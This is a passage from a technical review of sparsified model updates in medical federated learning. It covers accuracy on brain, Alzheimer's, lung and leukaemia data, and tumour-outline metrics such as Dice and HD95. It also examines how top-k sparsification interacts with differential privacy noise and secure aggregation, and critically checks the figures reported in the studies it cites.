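Sending a tenth of the weights made communication at most 2.3 times faster, presumably because some steps, such as opening connections, take the same time however little is sent. The format also includes the weights' positions, which are unnecessary when the mask is fixed. Over 200 rounds, the time saved would be about nine seconds for the smallest network and three and a half minutes for the largest. For a federation with links this good, that saving hardly justifies losing five points of accuracy.

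### Top-k on three public image sets

NeuroSFL prunes the model, while *CFL-SparseMed* (Habib, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) applies top-k sparsification to the gradients. The researchers used three public image sets: 2,101 brain MRI scans in three classes, 8,000 images in four classes related to Alzheimer's disease, and 3,609 lung cancer images. They divided each set among three simulated sites and trained a small network for 200 rounds. The network's name, CNN500k, suggests it has about half a million weights.

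These are the accuracies in per cent. The density labels follow the paper's definition of its parameter $K$ as the fraction sent:

| Images and division | 10% density | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, very uneven | 53.8 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 51.3 |
| Brain, less uneven | 66.4 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| Alzheimer's, very uneven | 77.9 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| Alzheimer's, less uneven | 82.1 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
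| Lung, very uneven | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Lung, less uneven | 98.2 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.2 |

In five of the six rows, sending 40% of the entries gave lower accuracy than sending 20%, and in the other row accuracy was practically equal. Habib and colleagues attribute the drops to lost information, which doesn't make sense if a higher $K$ means sites send more. They also write that, in their tests of random selection, lower rates preserve more of the gradient, which would be true only if $K$ were the fraction dropped. In that case, the columns would run from 90% density down to 60%, and the study would contain no evidence about low densities.

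The comparison with full updates is also weak. Habib and colleagues make it only for the very uneven brain scan data, where federated averaging reached 54.6% accuracy after 1,000 rounds and their sparse method reached 58.8% after 200. Both results are poor for a three-class task. The runs also differed in length and speed. The sparse method took 9,000 seconds and full averaging took 14,400, so each sparse round took 45 seconds, about three times as long as a full one.

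All the accuracies in the larger table have the same margin of ±0.5%, which real repeated runs would be unlikely to produce. The brain result of 58.81% also appears in another table with a margin of ±0.2%. Without a believable spread, differences of one or two points between neighbouring columns mean little.

In the method as printed, each site applies top-k to the gradient at every training step, then returns its full weights at the end of the round. Different steps pick different entries. If each step picked 10% of the entries independently, ten steps would change 65% of the weights, so the update the site sends would no longer be sparse. The procedure also doesn't include error feedback. Habib and colleagues may have run a different procedure, but a hospital can't use their results to estimate how much traffic it would save.

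In the table, dividing the data more evenly to reduce heterogeneity raised accuracy on the brain scans by 10 to 16 points, more than any change in $K$ did.

### Health records and densities below 10%

Fewer tests use patient records than scans. *Federated and distributed learning applications for electronic health records* (2023), a review, lists one bandwidth-efficient method for predicting deaths in hospital, and *MedHE* (2025) uses top-k with error feedback to train models across health care institutions. Both methods combine smaller messages with privacy protection, so they belong with the methods that add noise or encryption.

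The lowest density on patient data, 0.1%, comes from a leukaemia study. In *Entropy-Regularized Probabilistic Gates for Sparse Model Discovery in Scarce-Data Federated Learning*, Kovelakuntla Huthasana, Olama and Lundell (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish two types of acute leukaemia by the activity of 3,571 genes. Of the 72 patients, they kept 15 for testing and divided the rest among five simulated sites. At 0.1% density, the finished model contains between three and seven weights, depending on whether the full model has one or two per gene.

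Choosing which few weights to keep active is hard because an early mistake may be permanent. In E-FLoPS, each weight has a gate, a number that determines how likely the weight is to be active. Training adjusts the gates along with the weights, and a penalty keeps it from settling too early on one set of genes. Sites send both the chosen weights and their gates, so the messages are twice as large as those of a method that sends only weights.

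Over 30 runs with different random seeds, E-FLoPS was more accurate (p = 0.0007) than a method that kept only the largest weights after each round. It also did better over 30 different divisions of the patients. The gene for cystatin C appeared in 90% of its models and the gene for myeloperoxidase in 80%, and earlier research has linked both to the spread of cancer.

The result shows that a few genes can carry much of the information when a disease strongly affects them. It doesn't show how much sparsity reduces performance, because every federated model in the comparison was cut to the same density before testing. The test set also has only 15 patients, so a single error changes accuracy by almost seven points. Using more random seeds shows how much the training varies, but doesn't make up for having so few patients.

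Kovelakuntla Huthasana and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, where they knew which variables mattered. With twice as many cases as variables, the method found 94% of the relevant variables. With about a quarter as many cases as variables, it found only 14%. The leukaemia data have about one case for every 50 variables, so a gene's absence from the model doesn't show that it is irrelevant. A full set of 3,571 weights is only 14 kB, so hospitals don't need a sparse model to save bandwidth, but they might want one because doctors can inspect a handful of genes.

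### How average accuracy can hide harm

All of these studies evaluate sparsification mainly by average accuracy, which depends mostly on common cases and large hospitals. Sparsification can therefore remove a small hospital's contribution without changing the average much.

Suppose a large hospital has 9,000 cases and a small one has 1,000. Their model has four weights. Two help it recognise a common disease, one helps with a rare disease that only the small hospital treats, and one does something else. Each hospital sends its two largest changes, and the server also sends back only the two largest entries of the average:

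| Weight | Change at large hospital | Change at small hospital | Average of what they send | Server sends back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common disease, first | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Common disease, second | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.140 | −0.140 |
| Rare disease | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Other | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The small hospital sends its change for the rare disease because it is the hospital's largest change. The server then multiplies the change by 0.1, the hospital's share of the average, which reduces it from 0.12 to 0.012, and drops it. With full updates, the model weight would have moved by 0.012 and the model would have begun to learn about the disease.

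When only uploads are sparse, a small hospital that specialises in one disease can still pass on what it has learned, because top-k at each site ranks a hospital's changes only against each other. Small sites are at risk mainly from choices made for the whole federation, such as sparse downloads, pruning at the server or a shared mask. NeuroSFL helps small sites by giving every site's scores equal weight when it chooses its mask. Thapaliya and colleagues also tried weighting the scores by the amount of data at each site. Average accuracy at 50% density hardly changed (92.1%, compared with 92.4%), so equal weighting does not appear to reduce average accuracy.

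Top-k at each site can still drop the update for a rare condition when the hospital has many patients with a common one. Suppose 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a common disease and each changes one model weight by 0.1, while 20 have a rare disease and each changes a different weight by 0.5. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the changes are 0.04 for the common disease and 0.01 for the rare one. Although each patient with the rare disease has five times the effect, the resulting entry is only a quarter of the size, so top-k is less likely to keep it.

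Error feedback helps, but it takes time. If the server in the first example stored what it left out and the changes stayed the same in every round, the rare disease's entry would grow by 0.012 per round and overtake the second common entry in round 12. A federation that stopped after five rounds, as the Brazilian one did, would never send it. Error feedback can't help with a fixed mask, because the sites no longer train the weights outside it.

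The damage may barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of the small hospital's patients have the rare disease, and sparsification causes the model to detect it in 20 of them instead of 80. Accuracy over all 10,000 patients falls by only 0.6 percentage points, but it falls by 6 points at the small hospital and by 60 points among patients with the disease.

None of the four studies of sparse training reports results by site or patient group at the densities where harm is most likely. Thapaliya and colleagues report accuracy at each of the 21 sites, but only at 50% density, where the average loss of accuracy was negligible. Habib and colleagues give only overall accuracy for each set of images, and the leukaemia study has too few test patients to divide further.

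Dayan and colleagues compared EXAM's main model with the local model at every site where they could calculate an AUC. Flores and colleagues also examined Black and White patients separately at five sites around Boston, and found that federation helped both groups. They did not report the same checks for the model trained with 25% of the changes.

One site in the EXAM study had only two severe cases in its test results, so the model's measured sensitivity to severe cases there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Another site had only patients who needed no extra oxygen, so researchers could not calculate an AUC. To test whether sparsification worsens predictions for rare cases, researchers would often have to combine such patients from several sites and repeat the training many times.

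### Clinical densities and those in general machine learning

Most of these clinical tests used less sparse updates than those tried in general machine learning. Redie and colleagues tested their method at a density of 1% on everyday photographs, and Huang and colleagues tested theirs at 0.1%, though both lost accuracy at those densities. Work cited by Zhu and colleagues trained networks with less than 1% of the entries and reported no loss. No clinical study reported little or no loss from sparse updates at a density below 25%, or below 10% if Habib and colleagues' labels are right. Only the pruned models for brain age and leukaemia went below 10% without an obvious collapse in performance.

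Hospitals can't simply copy the lower percentages used in data centres, partly because they send far fewer updates. If a site sends 1% of its entries in each of 200 rounds, it sends each entry twice on average. Top-k chooses some entries much more often than others, so many would never be sent. A training run in a data centre that sends 0.1% of entries at each of 100,000 steps sends each entry 100 times on average, which gives error feedback many more chances to send the values it has stored.

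Error feedback also needs a lot of memory for large models. According to *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on training language models with very sparse communication, the store of unsent entries is as large as the full gradient and usually needs 32-bit numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 28 GB of extra memory at every site.

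## What sparsification does to tumour outlines

A model that outlines a tumour must classify every point in a scan, and doctors may use the outline to plan surgery or radiotherapy. Raza, Raggio and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust neurocomputing model in efficient federated brain tumour segmentation with sparsification*, tested how compressing model updates affects these outlines. They ran sparsification and quantisation separately and together, which shows how much data each method saves and how much it reduces accuracy.

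### Why a high Dice score can hide a bad outline

Dice compares the predicted and true tumour volumes, while HD95 compares their outlines. HD95 is the 95th percentile of the distances between the two outlines, so an HD95 of 10 mm means that 95% of outline points lie within 10 mm of the other outline.

Imagine a tumour shaped like a cube with 40 mm sides, in a scan made up of 1 mm cubes called voxels. The tumour fills 64,000 voxels, and 9,128 of them lie on its surface. One model marks the tumour perfectly but also marks 1,000 single voxels scattered about 60 mm away. Its Dice score is

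$$\frac{2 \times 64{,}000}{64{,}000 + 65{,}000} = 0.992.$$

Each stray voxel has its own outline, and together the stray voxels make up 5.2% of all the points on the two outlines. Because this is just over 5%, HD95 is about 60 mm. A second model marks a cube that is 1 mm too large on every side. Its Dice score is only 0.927, but its HD95 is 1 mm.

HD95 can also be misleading. If there were 900 stray voxels instead of 1,000, they would make up 4.7% of the points, and HD95 would drop from 60 mm to zero. It can be large even when the edge of the main tumour is correct. Software can remove stray marks by keeping only the largest connected region, although this would also erase a real second tumour. Manthe and colleagues left such clean-up out of their brain-tumour benchmark because it would hide differences between training methods. Raza and colleagues don't mention any clean-up, and some of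 their most heavily compressed models marked regions outside the brain.

### Four simulated hospitals

The study used MRI scans of 1,251 patients from a public collection, each with an expert's outline of the tumour. Raza and colleagues grouped the original institutions into four simulated sites with 511, 382, 151 and 140 patients, and kept 67 patients from three other institutions for testing. They also tried a version with 100 patients at each site, which they call IID. Each site still had patients from its own institutions, so the sites were equal in size but not necessarily alike.

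The sites trained a 3D U-Net, a standard type of network for outlining structures in scans, for 25 rounds with five passes through the data in each. A full update took up 19 MB, or about 4.8 million 32-bit numbers. To shrink it, the researchers used a method called FedWSOComp, which has three steps:

1. Sparsification alters the smallest entries in each layer of the update.
2. Quantisation sorts the layer's entries into a fixed number of groups and replaces each entry with its group's average. The number of groups is the number of levels.
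3. Huffman coding gives the most common values the shortest codes, which loses no information.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of three sparsification settings (20%, 30% and 60%), three numbers of quantisation levels (3, 32 and 64) and the two ways of dividing the patients. They then applied sparsification and quantisation separately to measure the effect of each, and trained a model with full updates for comparison.

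### Sparsification against quantisation

These are the results for the 67 test patients when the sites were unequal. The ± figures show the spread between patients:

| Updates | Dice | HD95 (mm) | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 9.0 ± 13.8 | 0% |
| Sparsification, 20% setting | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 57.4 ± 19.3 | 0% |
| Sparsification, 30% setting | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 56.0 ± 22.6 | 1% |
| Sparsification, 60% setting | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 23.0 ± 27.1 | 19% |
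| Quantisation, 3 levels | 0.85 ± 0.18 | 68.7 ± 14.6 | 73% |
| Quantisation, 32 levels | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 9.9 ± 14.5 | 69% |
| Quantisation, 64 levels | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 8.5 ± 13.0 | 68% |
| 32 levels and 60% setting | 0.97 ± 0.14 | 13.3 ± 15.2 | 71% |

The model trained with sparsification at the 30% setting had the same Dice score as the one trained with full updates, but its HD95 was six times as large. Anyone who looked only at Dice would have missed the problem. Quantisation with 64 levels did not visibly worsen either measure and saved far more data than any sparsification setting.

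Raza and colleagues recommend using both methods and credit the results to their "synergistic combination". Their figures suggest that nearly all of the saving came from quantisation. Adding sparsification to 32-level quantisation raised the saving from 69% to 71%. With 32 or 64 levels, and with equal or unequal sites, HD95 was 2 to 5 mm higher with the 60% setting than without it. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between patients, but all four are in the same direction.

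Quantisation would have saved 81% instead of 68% with six-bit codes, without changing the model. Six bits are enough to number 64 levels, but the messages used about ten bits per entry. All the savings in the table come from the round with the smallest message, so the average savings may have been lower.

Three levels are clearly too few. The eight-entry update used earlier to illustrate top-k shows why:

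$$(0.30,\ -0.05,\ 0.02,\ -0.40,\ 0.10,\ 0.00,\ -0.15,\ 0.08)$$

The best division into three groups puts 0.30 and −0.40 each in its own group and the other six entries in a third, whose average is exactly zero. The result is the same as top-k with $k = 2$. So when most changes in a layer are small, quantisation with very few levels has much the same effect as sparsification.

### Small changes that become larger

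The sparsification in this study was not ordinary top-k. Raza and colleagues call it "soft" because it clips entries below a cut-off, keeps their signs and adds no zeros. This presumably means that it moves small entries up to the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.15, the example becomes

$$(0.30,\ -0.15,\ 0.15,\ -0.40,\ 0.15,\ 0.00,\ -0.15,\ 0.15).$$

The change of 0.02 is now more than seven times too large. The total squared error is 0.034, compared with 0.019 if the site had set the same small entries to zero. Soft clipping can therefore distort an update more than setting small entries to zero would, which may explain some of the damage to the outlines.

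Sparsification saved so little data because a site still has to send something for every entry, unlike with top-k. The saving comes only from giving a short code to the value that many entries now share.

The percentages are harder to interpret, because the paper calls them both a "sparsification rate" and a "retention ratio". If 60% is the share of entries clipped, that would explain why this setting saved the most data and why the researchers turned sparsification off by setting the rate to zero. But this setting also gave the best outlines, which would make more sense if 60% were the share left intact. The reported saving of 19% doesn't settle the question, because an efficient code would save more either way, about 55% if the site clipped 60% of entries and about 36% if it clipped 40%.

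*FEDZIP* (Malekijoo, Malekijou and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method with the same three steps, but its wording is also ambiguous. It recommends a "lower rate", such as "less than Top-0.2", for some weights, which could mean altering fewer entries or keeping fewer. It isn't safe to read the study's 30% or 60% as a density until someone checks the code behind it.

### How far to trust the numbers

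Raza and colleagues report a surprisingly high Dice score of 0.99 after 25 rounds. Manthe and colleagues trained a larger network for 300 rounds with full updates, using an earlier release of the same collection, also with 1,251 patients. Their Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.924, and a model that was part of a winning competition entry scored 0.921. Yet the outlines from Raza and colleagues were worse, with an HD95 of 9.0 mm, compared with an average of 4.7 mm over three tumour regions in the benchmark. The two studies tested on different patients, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in Dice scores. Raza and colleagues may have calculated Dice differently. Comparisons between their own runs are safer, because any such difference would affect all of them.

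The spread in HD95 is often larger than the average, so most patients probably had small errors and a few had very large ones. With 67 patients, the averages are uncertain by roughly 2 to 3 mm. The rises from 9.0 mm to 23.0 mm and 56.0 mm are far too large to come from the choice of patients. The difference between 9.0 mm for full updates and 8.5 mm for 64 levels is well within the uncertainty.

These spreads don't measure how much the results would change if the researchers trained the same model again, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Some results suggest that this variation could be large. Adding 32-level quantisation to the 60% setting lowered HD95 from 23.0 to 13.3 mm, although losing more information should not improve an outline. At the largest site, the local model had an HD95 of 87 mm with the same combination, compared with 6 mm with 32-level quantisation alone.

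Sparsification damaged the outlines more when the sites were equal. At the 60% setting, HD95 was 41.1 mm, compared with 12.6 mm for full updates, and Dice fell from 0.99 to 0.94. However, this version used only 400 training patients instead of 1,184, and Raza and colleagues attribute some of its weaker results to the smaller number. The comparison therefore can't show whether sparsification is safer when hospitals differ. The paper also lists one small institution as both a training and a test institution in this version, so the test may not have been fully independent.

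### The claim of 1,085-fold compression

Onaizah, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced FedWSOComp in *Deep learning based brain tumour architecture for weight sharing optimization*. They say that it compresses updates by a factor of up to 1,085 and saves up to 99% of bandwidth. The highest compression factor Raza and colleagues measured was 3.77, with three levels, where the outlines were useless. With 32 levels and the 60% setting, the factor was 3.40.

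The compression factor of 1,085 also appears in the 2021 FedZip paper by Malekijoo and colleagues, who reached it with a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits. For a larger network trained on the same digits, the factor was only 194. For the four-layer network, the main results table lists a message size of 7.8 kB, down from 4.79 MB. That is a factor of 614, so 1,085 was presumably the factor for the best single message.

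FedZip can reach such factors because it sets small changes to zero and then groups the values into three levels. Nearly all the values fall into one group, so the site sends only the positions of the exceptions. Accuracy on the digits fell only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8% for the small network and from 94.8% to 93.3% for the larger one. But recognising a digit requires only one answer per image, so it may tolerate errors that would ruin an outline.

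Some of the gap between the compression factors of 1,085 and 3.77 comes from inefficient coding. Two bits can encode three levels, but Raza and colleagues used about 8.5 bits per entry. Two-bit codes would have raised their compression factor to 16. Much higher factors require nearly all entries to fall into one group, as they did in FedZip. Whether this happens depends on the network and its updates, so a hospital can't assume that a factor reached on digits will hold for brain scans.

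### What carries over to ordinary top-k

Raza and colleagues' method appears to enlarge small entries, and they describe no error feedback that would correct the distortion in later rounds. Their study therefore doesn't show that ordinary top-k with error feedback would ruin tumour outlines. *FedSparQ* (2025), designed for devices such as phones and sensors, does use error feedback with its sparse, quantised updates. An earlier brain-tumour federation lost little accuracy at 40% density, so some sparsification can work on this task.

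Error feedback might work less well in such a short training run, though, because at a low density many small changes could still be unsent after 25 rounds. If those changes mainly refine the tumour's edge or suppress stray marks, omitting them might barely affect Dice. A direct test would train the same U-Net using top-k, with and without error feedback, and compare the results with 64-level quantisation on both Dice and HD95.

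Other studies of outlining don't fill this gap. In *Equitable Federated Learning with NCA*, Lemke, Konstantin and colleagues (2025) tested a form of top-k. They trained U-Nets across five simulated sites to outline the liver in ultrasound images of fetuses and the lungs in chest X-rays. In one version, each site sent only the weights that had changed most since the last round. In another, it sent every weight using four bits. They report that compression substantially reduced accuracy, but they measured only Dice. The training sets were also tiny, with 51 ultrasound patients and 25 X-rays.

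Their result also shows that quantisation can do harm. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and the sites quantised the full weights, which is riskier than quantising only the changes to them. Lemke and colleagues' solution was a much smaller model (284 kB) that matched the uncompressed U-Net's Dice scores and needed no further compression.

Pruning studies have the same gap. Bagri, Garg and Sundaresan (2026) point out in *FedASAP* that most work on federated pruning doesn't test tasks that need precise boundaries. In their method, each hospital removes groups of weights that contribute little on its own scans, then trains the rest to compensate. This removed 45% of the weights from a model for brain tumours and 73% from one for another type of brain lesion. The pruned models had Dice scores of 0.796 and 0.743, higher than the comparison methods. These headline results don't measure how far the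 outlines were from the true ones.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized federated learning for abdominal multi‐organ segmentation based on frequency domain aggregation*, did measure outlines, but they changed how the server averages weights and didn't test sparsification. Their server splits each layer's weights into broad patterns and fine detail, and combines only the broad patterns across hospitals. On abdominal MRI scans, this nearly halved the average distance between the predicted and true outlines, from 3.64 to 1.85 mm, but raised the Dice score only from 49.5% to 50.1%, so the method would have seemed barely worthwhile if judged by Dice alone.

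## How sparsification combines with noise and encryption

Sparse updates don't protect patients on their own, but they might reduce the noise and encryption needed for formal protection, since each site sends fewer numbers. Top-k makes this reduction harder to achieve because its selection depends on patients' records and differs between sites.

### Noise on fewer entries

If a system adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each of $k$ entries, the noise has a length of about

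$$\sigma C\sqrt{k}.$$

In the earlier example with 1.2 million weights and σ = 4.84, sending 1% of the entries cuts the length of the noise vector from 5,300$C$ to 530$C$.

Sparsification also shortens the update, however. Suppose the full update has a length of 1 and the clipping bound is also 1. Random-k at 1% density keeps about 1% of the squared length, which leaves an update of length 0.1. The update and the noise have both shrunk tenfold, so the federation has gained nothing. It gains only if it lowers the clipping bound to match the shorter update:

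| What a site sends | Length of update | Clipping bound | Length of noise | Noise relative to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Random 1%, same bound | 0.1 | 1 | 530 | 5,300 |
| Random 1%, lower bound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53 | 530 |
| Largest 1%, lower bound | 0.7 | 0.7 | 370 | 530 |

The last row assumes that the largest 1% of entries hold half of the update's squared length. When the bound matches the length of the update being sent, the noise is 530 times as long as that update for both kinds of selection. Top-k is better because the entries it sends hold half of the full update's squared length, compared with 1% for the other kind of selection.

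Even with a lower clipping bound, random-k may not do better than full updates over a whole training run. At 1% density, a site sends each entry about once in 100 rounds. If a weight's change is the same in every round, 100 full updates add up to 100 times that change but only 10 times the noise of one update, because the noise partly cancels. Random-k sends the change once with a tenth of the noise of one full update, so the ratio of change to noise is the same. Real changes vary from round to round, so random-k could still do slightly better or worse.

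### What it costs to choose positions privately

The positions that top-k selects can reveal whether a patient's record was used in training. Suppose a hospital's message includes the weight for a rare disease only because of one patient. The probability that the weight's position appears is then one with that patient's record and zero without it. Differential privacy requires the two probabilities to be within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other, apart from the small allowance δ, so this selection violates it. Adding noise to the values doesn't change which positions are sent.

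Hospitals can choose positions privately by using part of their privacy budget. For example, each hospital could vote by marking its $k$ largest entries with a 1 and the rest with a 0, and the server would add up the lists with noise. One hospital can change $k$ of the totals by 1 each, so the noise on every total has to be proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. At 1% density, $\sqrt{k}$ is 110, and with σ = 4.84 the noise on each total has a standard deviation of about 530. With ten hospitals, a position can get at most ten votes, so the choice of positions would depend mostly on the noise.

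### Private selection on brain scans

Li and colleagues used the sparse vector technique, another form of private selection, in the brain-tumour federation whose training times were given earlier. They grouped 242 patients by the institution that had scanned them to simulate 13 sites, and tested the model on 43 other patients.

The researchers began without noise, with each site sending only its largest changes and limiting each change to a fixed range. Sending more of the update generally gave better Dice scores, but the loss from sending only 40% was almost negligible. They did not use the sparsity to shrink the messages, leaving that for later work.

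They then made both the selection and the values private:

1. The site adds noise to the threshold that an entry must pass.
2. It draws an entry at random, limits it to the range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$, adds noise to its absolute value and compares the result with the noisy threshold.
3. If the entry passes, the site adds fresh noise to its value, limits it to the same range again and puts it on the list.
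4. The site repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list contains the chosen share of entries.

The noise in step 3 follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its scale is

$$\frac{q\,s}{\varepsilon_3},$$

where $q$ is the number of entries sent, $s = 2\gamma$ is the most that one entry can change, and $\varepsilon_3$ is the part of the budget for values.

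With the same noise settings, sending 10% of the update gave a better model than sending 40%. The entries share a fixed privacy budget, so at 40% density there are four times as many entries and each gets four times as much noise, which makes the noise vector eight times as long. Gaussian noise scaled to the length of the whole update would be only twice as long, so much of the advantage of the lower density comes from an inefficient way of adding noise. Li and colleagues call their allocation of the privacy budget conservative, and they planned to try adding noise during training instead.

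It is unclear how much privacy the experiment provided. The researchers set γ to 0.0001, and 10% of the model is 120,000 entries. If $q$ in the noise formula is the number of entries sent and $\varepsilon_3 = 1$, the noise would have a scale of 24, which is 240,000 times γ and too large for any model to learn. But the paper also uses $q$ for the fraction sent. If the experiments used 0.1 in the formula, the scale would be 0.00002, a fifth of γ. The model could then learn, but the stated guarantee would not hold. The paper also gives no total ε for the 300 rounds. The comparison between 10% and 40% is still informative because both versions used the same settings, but it doesn't show that a hospital could get a useful tumour model with strong privacy.

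### A fixed mask for predicting deaths in hospital

A federation can choose which weights to train without using any of its privacy budget if the choice doesn't depend on its sites' patient data. *Constrained Differentially Private Federated Learning for Low-bandwidth Devices* (Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the server train the model briefly on public records and select the weights with the largest gradients. The sites then train only those weights for the whole run. Because every site sends updates for the same weights, secure aggregation works as usual.

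The test used records of 1.27 million admissions to 415 American hospitals. The model used information from the first day of each admission, such as age, type of admission and drugs given, to predict which patients would die in hospital. It had about 1.5 million weights, and 100 sites took part in each of 100 rounds.

The full version of *Constrained Differentially Private Federated Learning for Low-bandwidth Devices* reports clipping bounds that match the arithmetic above: 1.40 for full updates, 0.16 for a random 1% of weights and 1.18 for the chosen 1%. The random weights therefore accounted for 1.3% of the squared length, close to their share of the weights, and the chosen ones for about 71%. Part of that 71% may come from training only the chosen weights, which tends to make their changes larger. With σ = 1.49, the noise in the average is 18 times as long as the clipping bound for full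 updates, 1.8 times at 1% density and 0.6 times at 0.1%.

These are the AUCs with and without noise. The sites drew a new random selection in every round, while the chosen mask stayed the same:

| Weights sent | No noise | With noise | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Random 10% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Chosen 10% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Random 5% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Chosen 5% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
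| Random 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Chosen 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Sparsification made noise less harmful. Noise lowered the AUC by 0.10 with full updates but did not lower it with the chosen 0.1%. However, sparsification to that density had already lowered the AUC by 0.06. The best private models all reached 0.76, so hospitals recovered less than half of the AUC they had lost to noise with full updates.

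Choosing the weights carefully mattered only at very low density. At 5% and 10%, random selection did slightly better than the chosen mask, though it also used somewhat more of the privacy budget. The chosen mask achieves the same AUC with much smaller messages (sending 0.1% of the weights takes 6 kB instead of 6 MB), but this reduction matters little for a hospital with a good connection.

The guarantee covers a whole hospital, but it is less impressive because the hospitals were artificial. Kerkouche and colleagues mixed the patients at random and divided them among 5,010 "virtual" hospitals of 203 patients each. With so many sites, the server can pick only 2% of them per round, which lowers ε, and mixing the patients removes most differences between sites. Ten real hospitals taking part in all 100 rounds would need a σ of about 48 for a total ε of 1. Even at 0.1% density, the norm of the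 noise in their average would be nearly 190 times the clipping bound.

The public data are also a problem. The researchers found no public dataset with the same variables, so they took 356 patients from their own dataset, and balancing deaths and survivors reduced these to 24. Those 24 were enough to find a good mask, which is encouraging, but the privacy guarantee does not cover them, and a real federation would have to find patients willing to go without it. The researchers also tried letting the sites vote privately on the positions, but this used part of the privacy budget and gave lower accuracy.

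The reported AUCs come from the round when each method did best on the test patients, so all of them are somewhat too high. The comparison also includes only versions of one large network. A logistic regression on the same 7,280 inputs would have 7,281 weights, about 0.5% as many as the network, and would achieve most of the noise reduction without sparsification.

*Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a method that avoids choosing individual positions. Each site applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the update as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and sends only the strengths of the slowest waves, with noise added. Every site uses the same waves, so their messages can be added up. The server then searches for a sparse update that fits the total. With noise, this method also reached an AUC of 0.76 on the hospital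 data at 5% and 10% density, but only 0.51 at 0.1%. It reduces the size of uploads but not downloads.

Protecting individual patients instead of whole hospitals should need less noise. In *Privacy-Preserving and Bandwidth-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021), the same group used a private, bandwidth-saving method to train a model that predicts hospital deaths. They concluded that strong patient-level privacy reduces accuracy only moderately.

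### Why cancelling masks fail when positions differ

Top-k causes a different problem for secure aggregation. In the earlier example, the weighted changes to one weight from hospitals A, B and C were 24, −6 and 20 thousandths. The hospitals added masks and sent 293, 883 and 862, and the masks cancelled in the sum.

Suppose each hospital uses top-k, and B leaves this weight out because its change is too small. The server should get 24 + 20 = 44. Instead it gets 293 + 862 = 1,155, which wraps round to 155. The total is wrong because B's half of two masks is missing. B could fix this by sending its masks with a change of zero, which comes to 889. The total would then be 2,044, which wraps round to 44. But B would have to send such a number for every weight it left out, so its message would be as long as a full update.

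Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025), in *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, review several ways round this.

**A shared mask** makes every site send the same positions. The sites can choose it from public data, as above, or at random. Random positions need no public data, but Xu and colleagues found that they make training much slower. On handwritten digits at 0.5% density without noise, top-k passed 90% accuracy within ten rounds, while random-k reached only about 70% after 45 rounds. Another version, in which each pair of sites shares its own random positions, has the same weakness.

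Using the union of positions lets each site choose its own positions. The sites announce their choices, then each sends a masked number for every position on anyone's list. If ten sites at 1% density choose independently, the union contains 9.6% of the weights, so the messages are nearly ten times as long as planned. The announced positions also still reveal something about patients.

Trusted hardware can combine the updates in a sealed part of the server's processor. The sites must then trust the manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such processors, for example by watching their memory use.

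### Hiding positions with three servers

Xu and colleagues' own system, Clover, hides the positions by dividing the work among three servers run by separate organisations. Each site splits its numbers into random shares. In arithmetic that wraps round at 1,000, a site could split 24 into 417, 852 and 755, which add up to 2,024 and so wrap round to 24. Each server receives two of the three shares, which reveal nothing about the number without the third. Any two servers could reconstruct the number together, so the system is safe only if no two collude.

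To send a sparse update, a site moves its $k$ chosen values to the front of the list and sends the servers secret shares of the values and of the reordering that puts them back. The servers fill the remaining entries with zeros and restore the original order using only the shares, so none of them learns a position. They then add up the sites' updates, each server adds its own noise, and they reveal only the noisy sum.

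The table gives the costs per round with ten sites at 1% density, over simulated 100 Mbit/s links. The stricter version also detects a server that tampers with the calculation:

| Model and version | Upload per site | Data exchanged per server | Time on servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 million weights, basic | 0.25 MB | 75 MB | 8 s |
| 0.43 million weights, stricter | 0.25 MB | 201 MB | 29 s |
| 11.2 million weights, basic | 6.5 MB | 1,950 MB | 184 s |
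| 11.2 million weights, stricter | 6.5 MB | 5,200 MB | 673 s |

Clover moves traffic from the sites to the servers and increases the total. For the larger model, each site uploads 6.5 MB instead of about 43 MB, but each server exchanges almost 2 GB. The sites save less than expected at 1% density because each entry takes up about 490 bits after sharing. A hospital could upload a full masked update of this model in less than four seconds at 100 Mbit/s, while Clover's servers need at least three minutes. Clover might suit sites with very slow connections if the servers have fast links between them.

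Clover also loses the noise reduction that sparsification was meant to bring. Because the positions are secret, the servers have to add noise to every entry of the sum, including the zeros. The noise has length $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$, the same as for full updates. As expected, accuracy was similar to that of private training with full updates.

Top-k still did better than random positions at the same density. On handwritten digits at 0.5% density, Clover reached about 97% accuracy with a total ε of 6.59, compared with roughly 80% for a shared random mask. FedSel, an older method in which each site privately picks one entry from its top-k list and adds its own noise, reached only about 70% with an ε of 10,000. But Xu and colleagues set δ to 0.01, a thousand times the usual value in this field, so the guarantee is much weaker than the same ε would give at the usual δ. None of the tests used clinical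 data.

### Secret positions without extra servers

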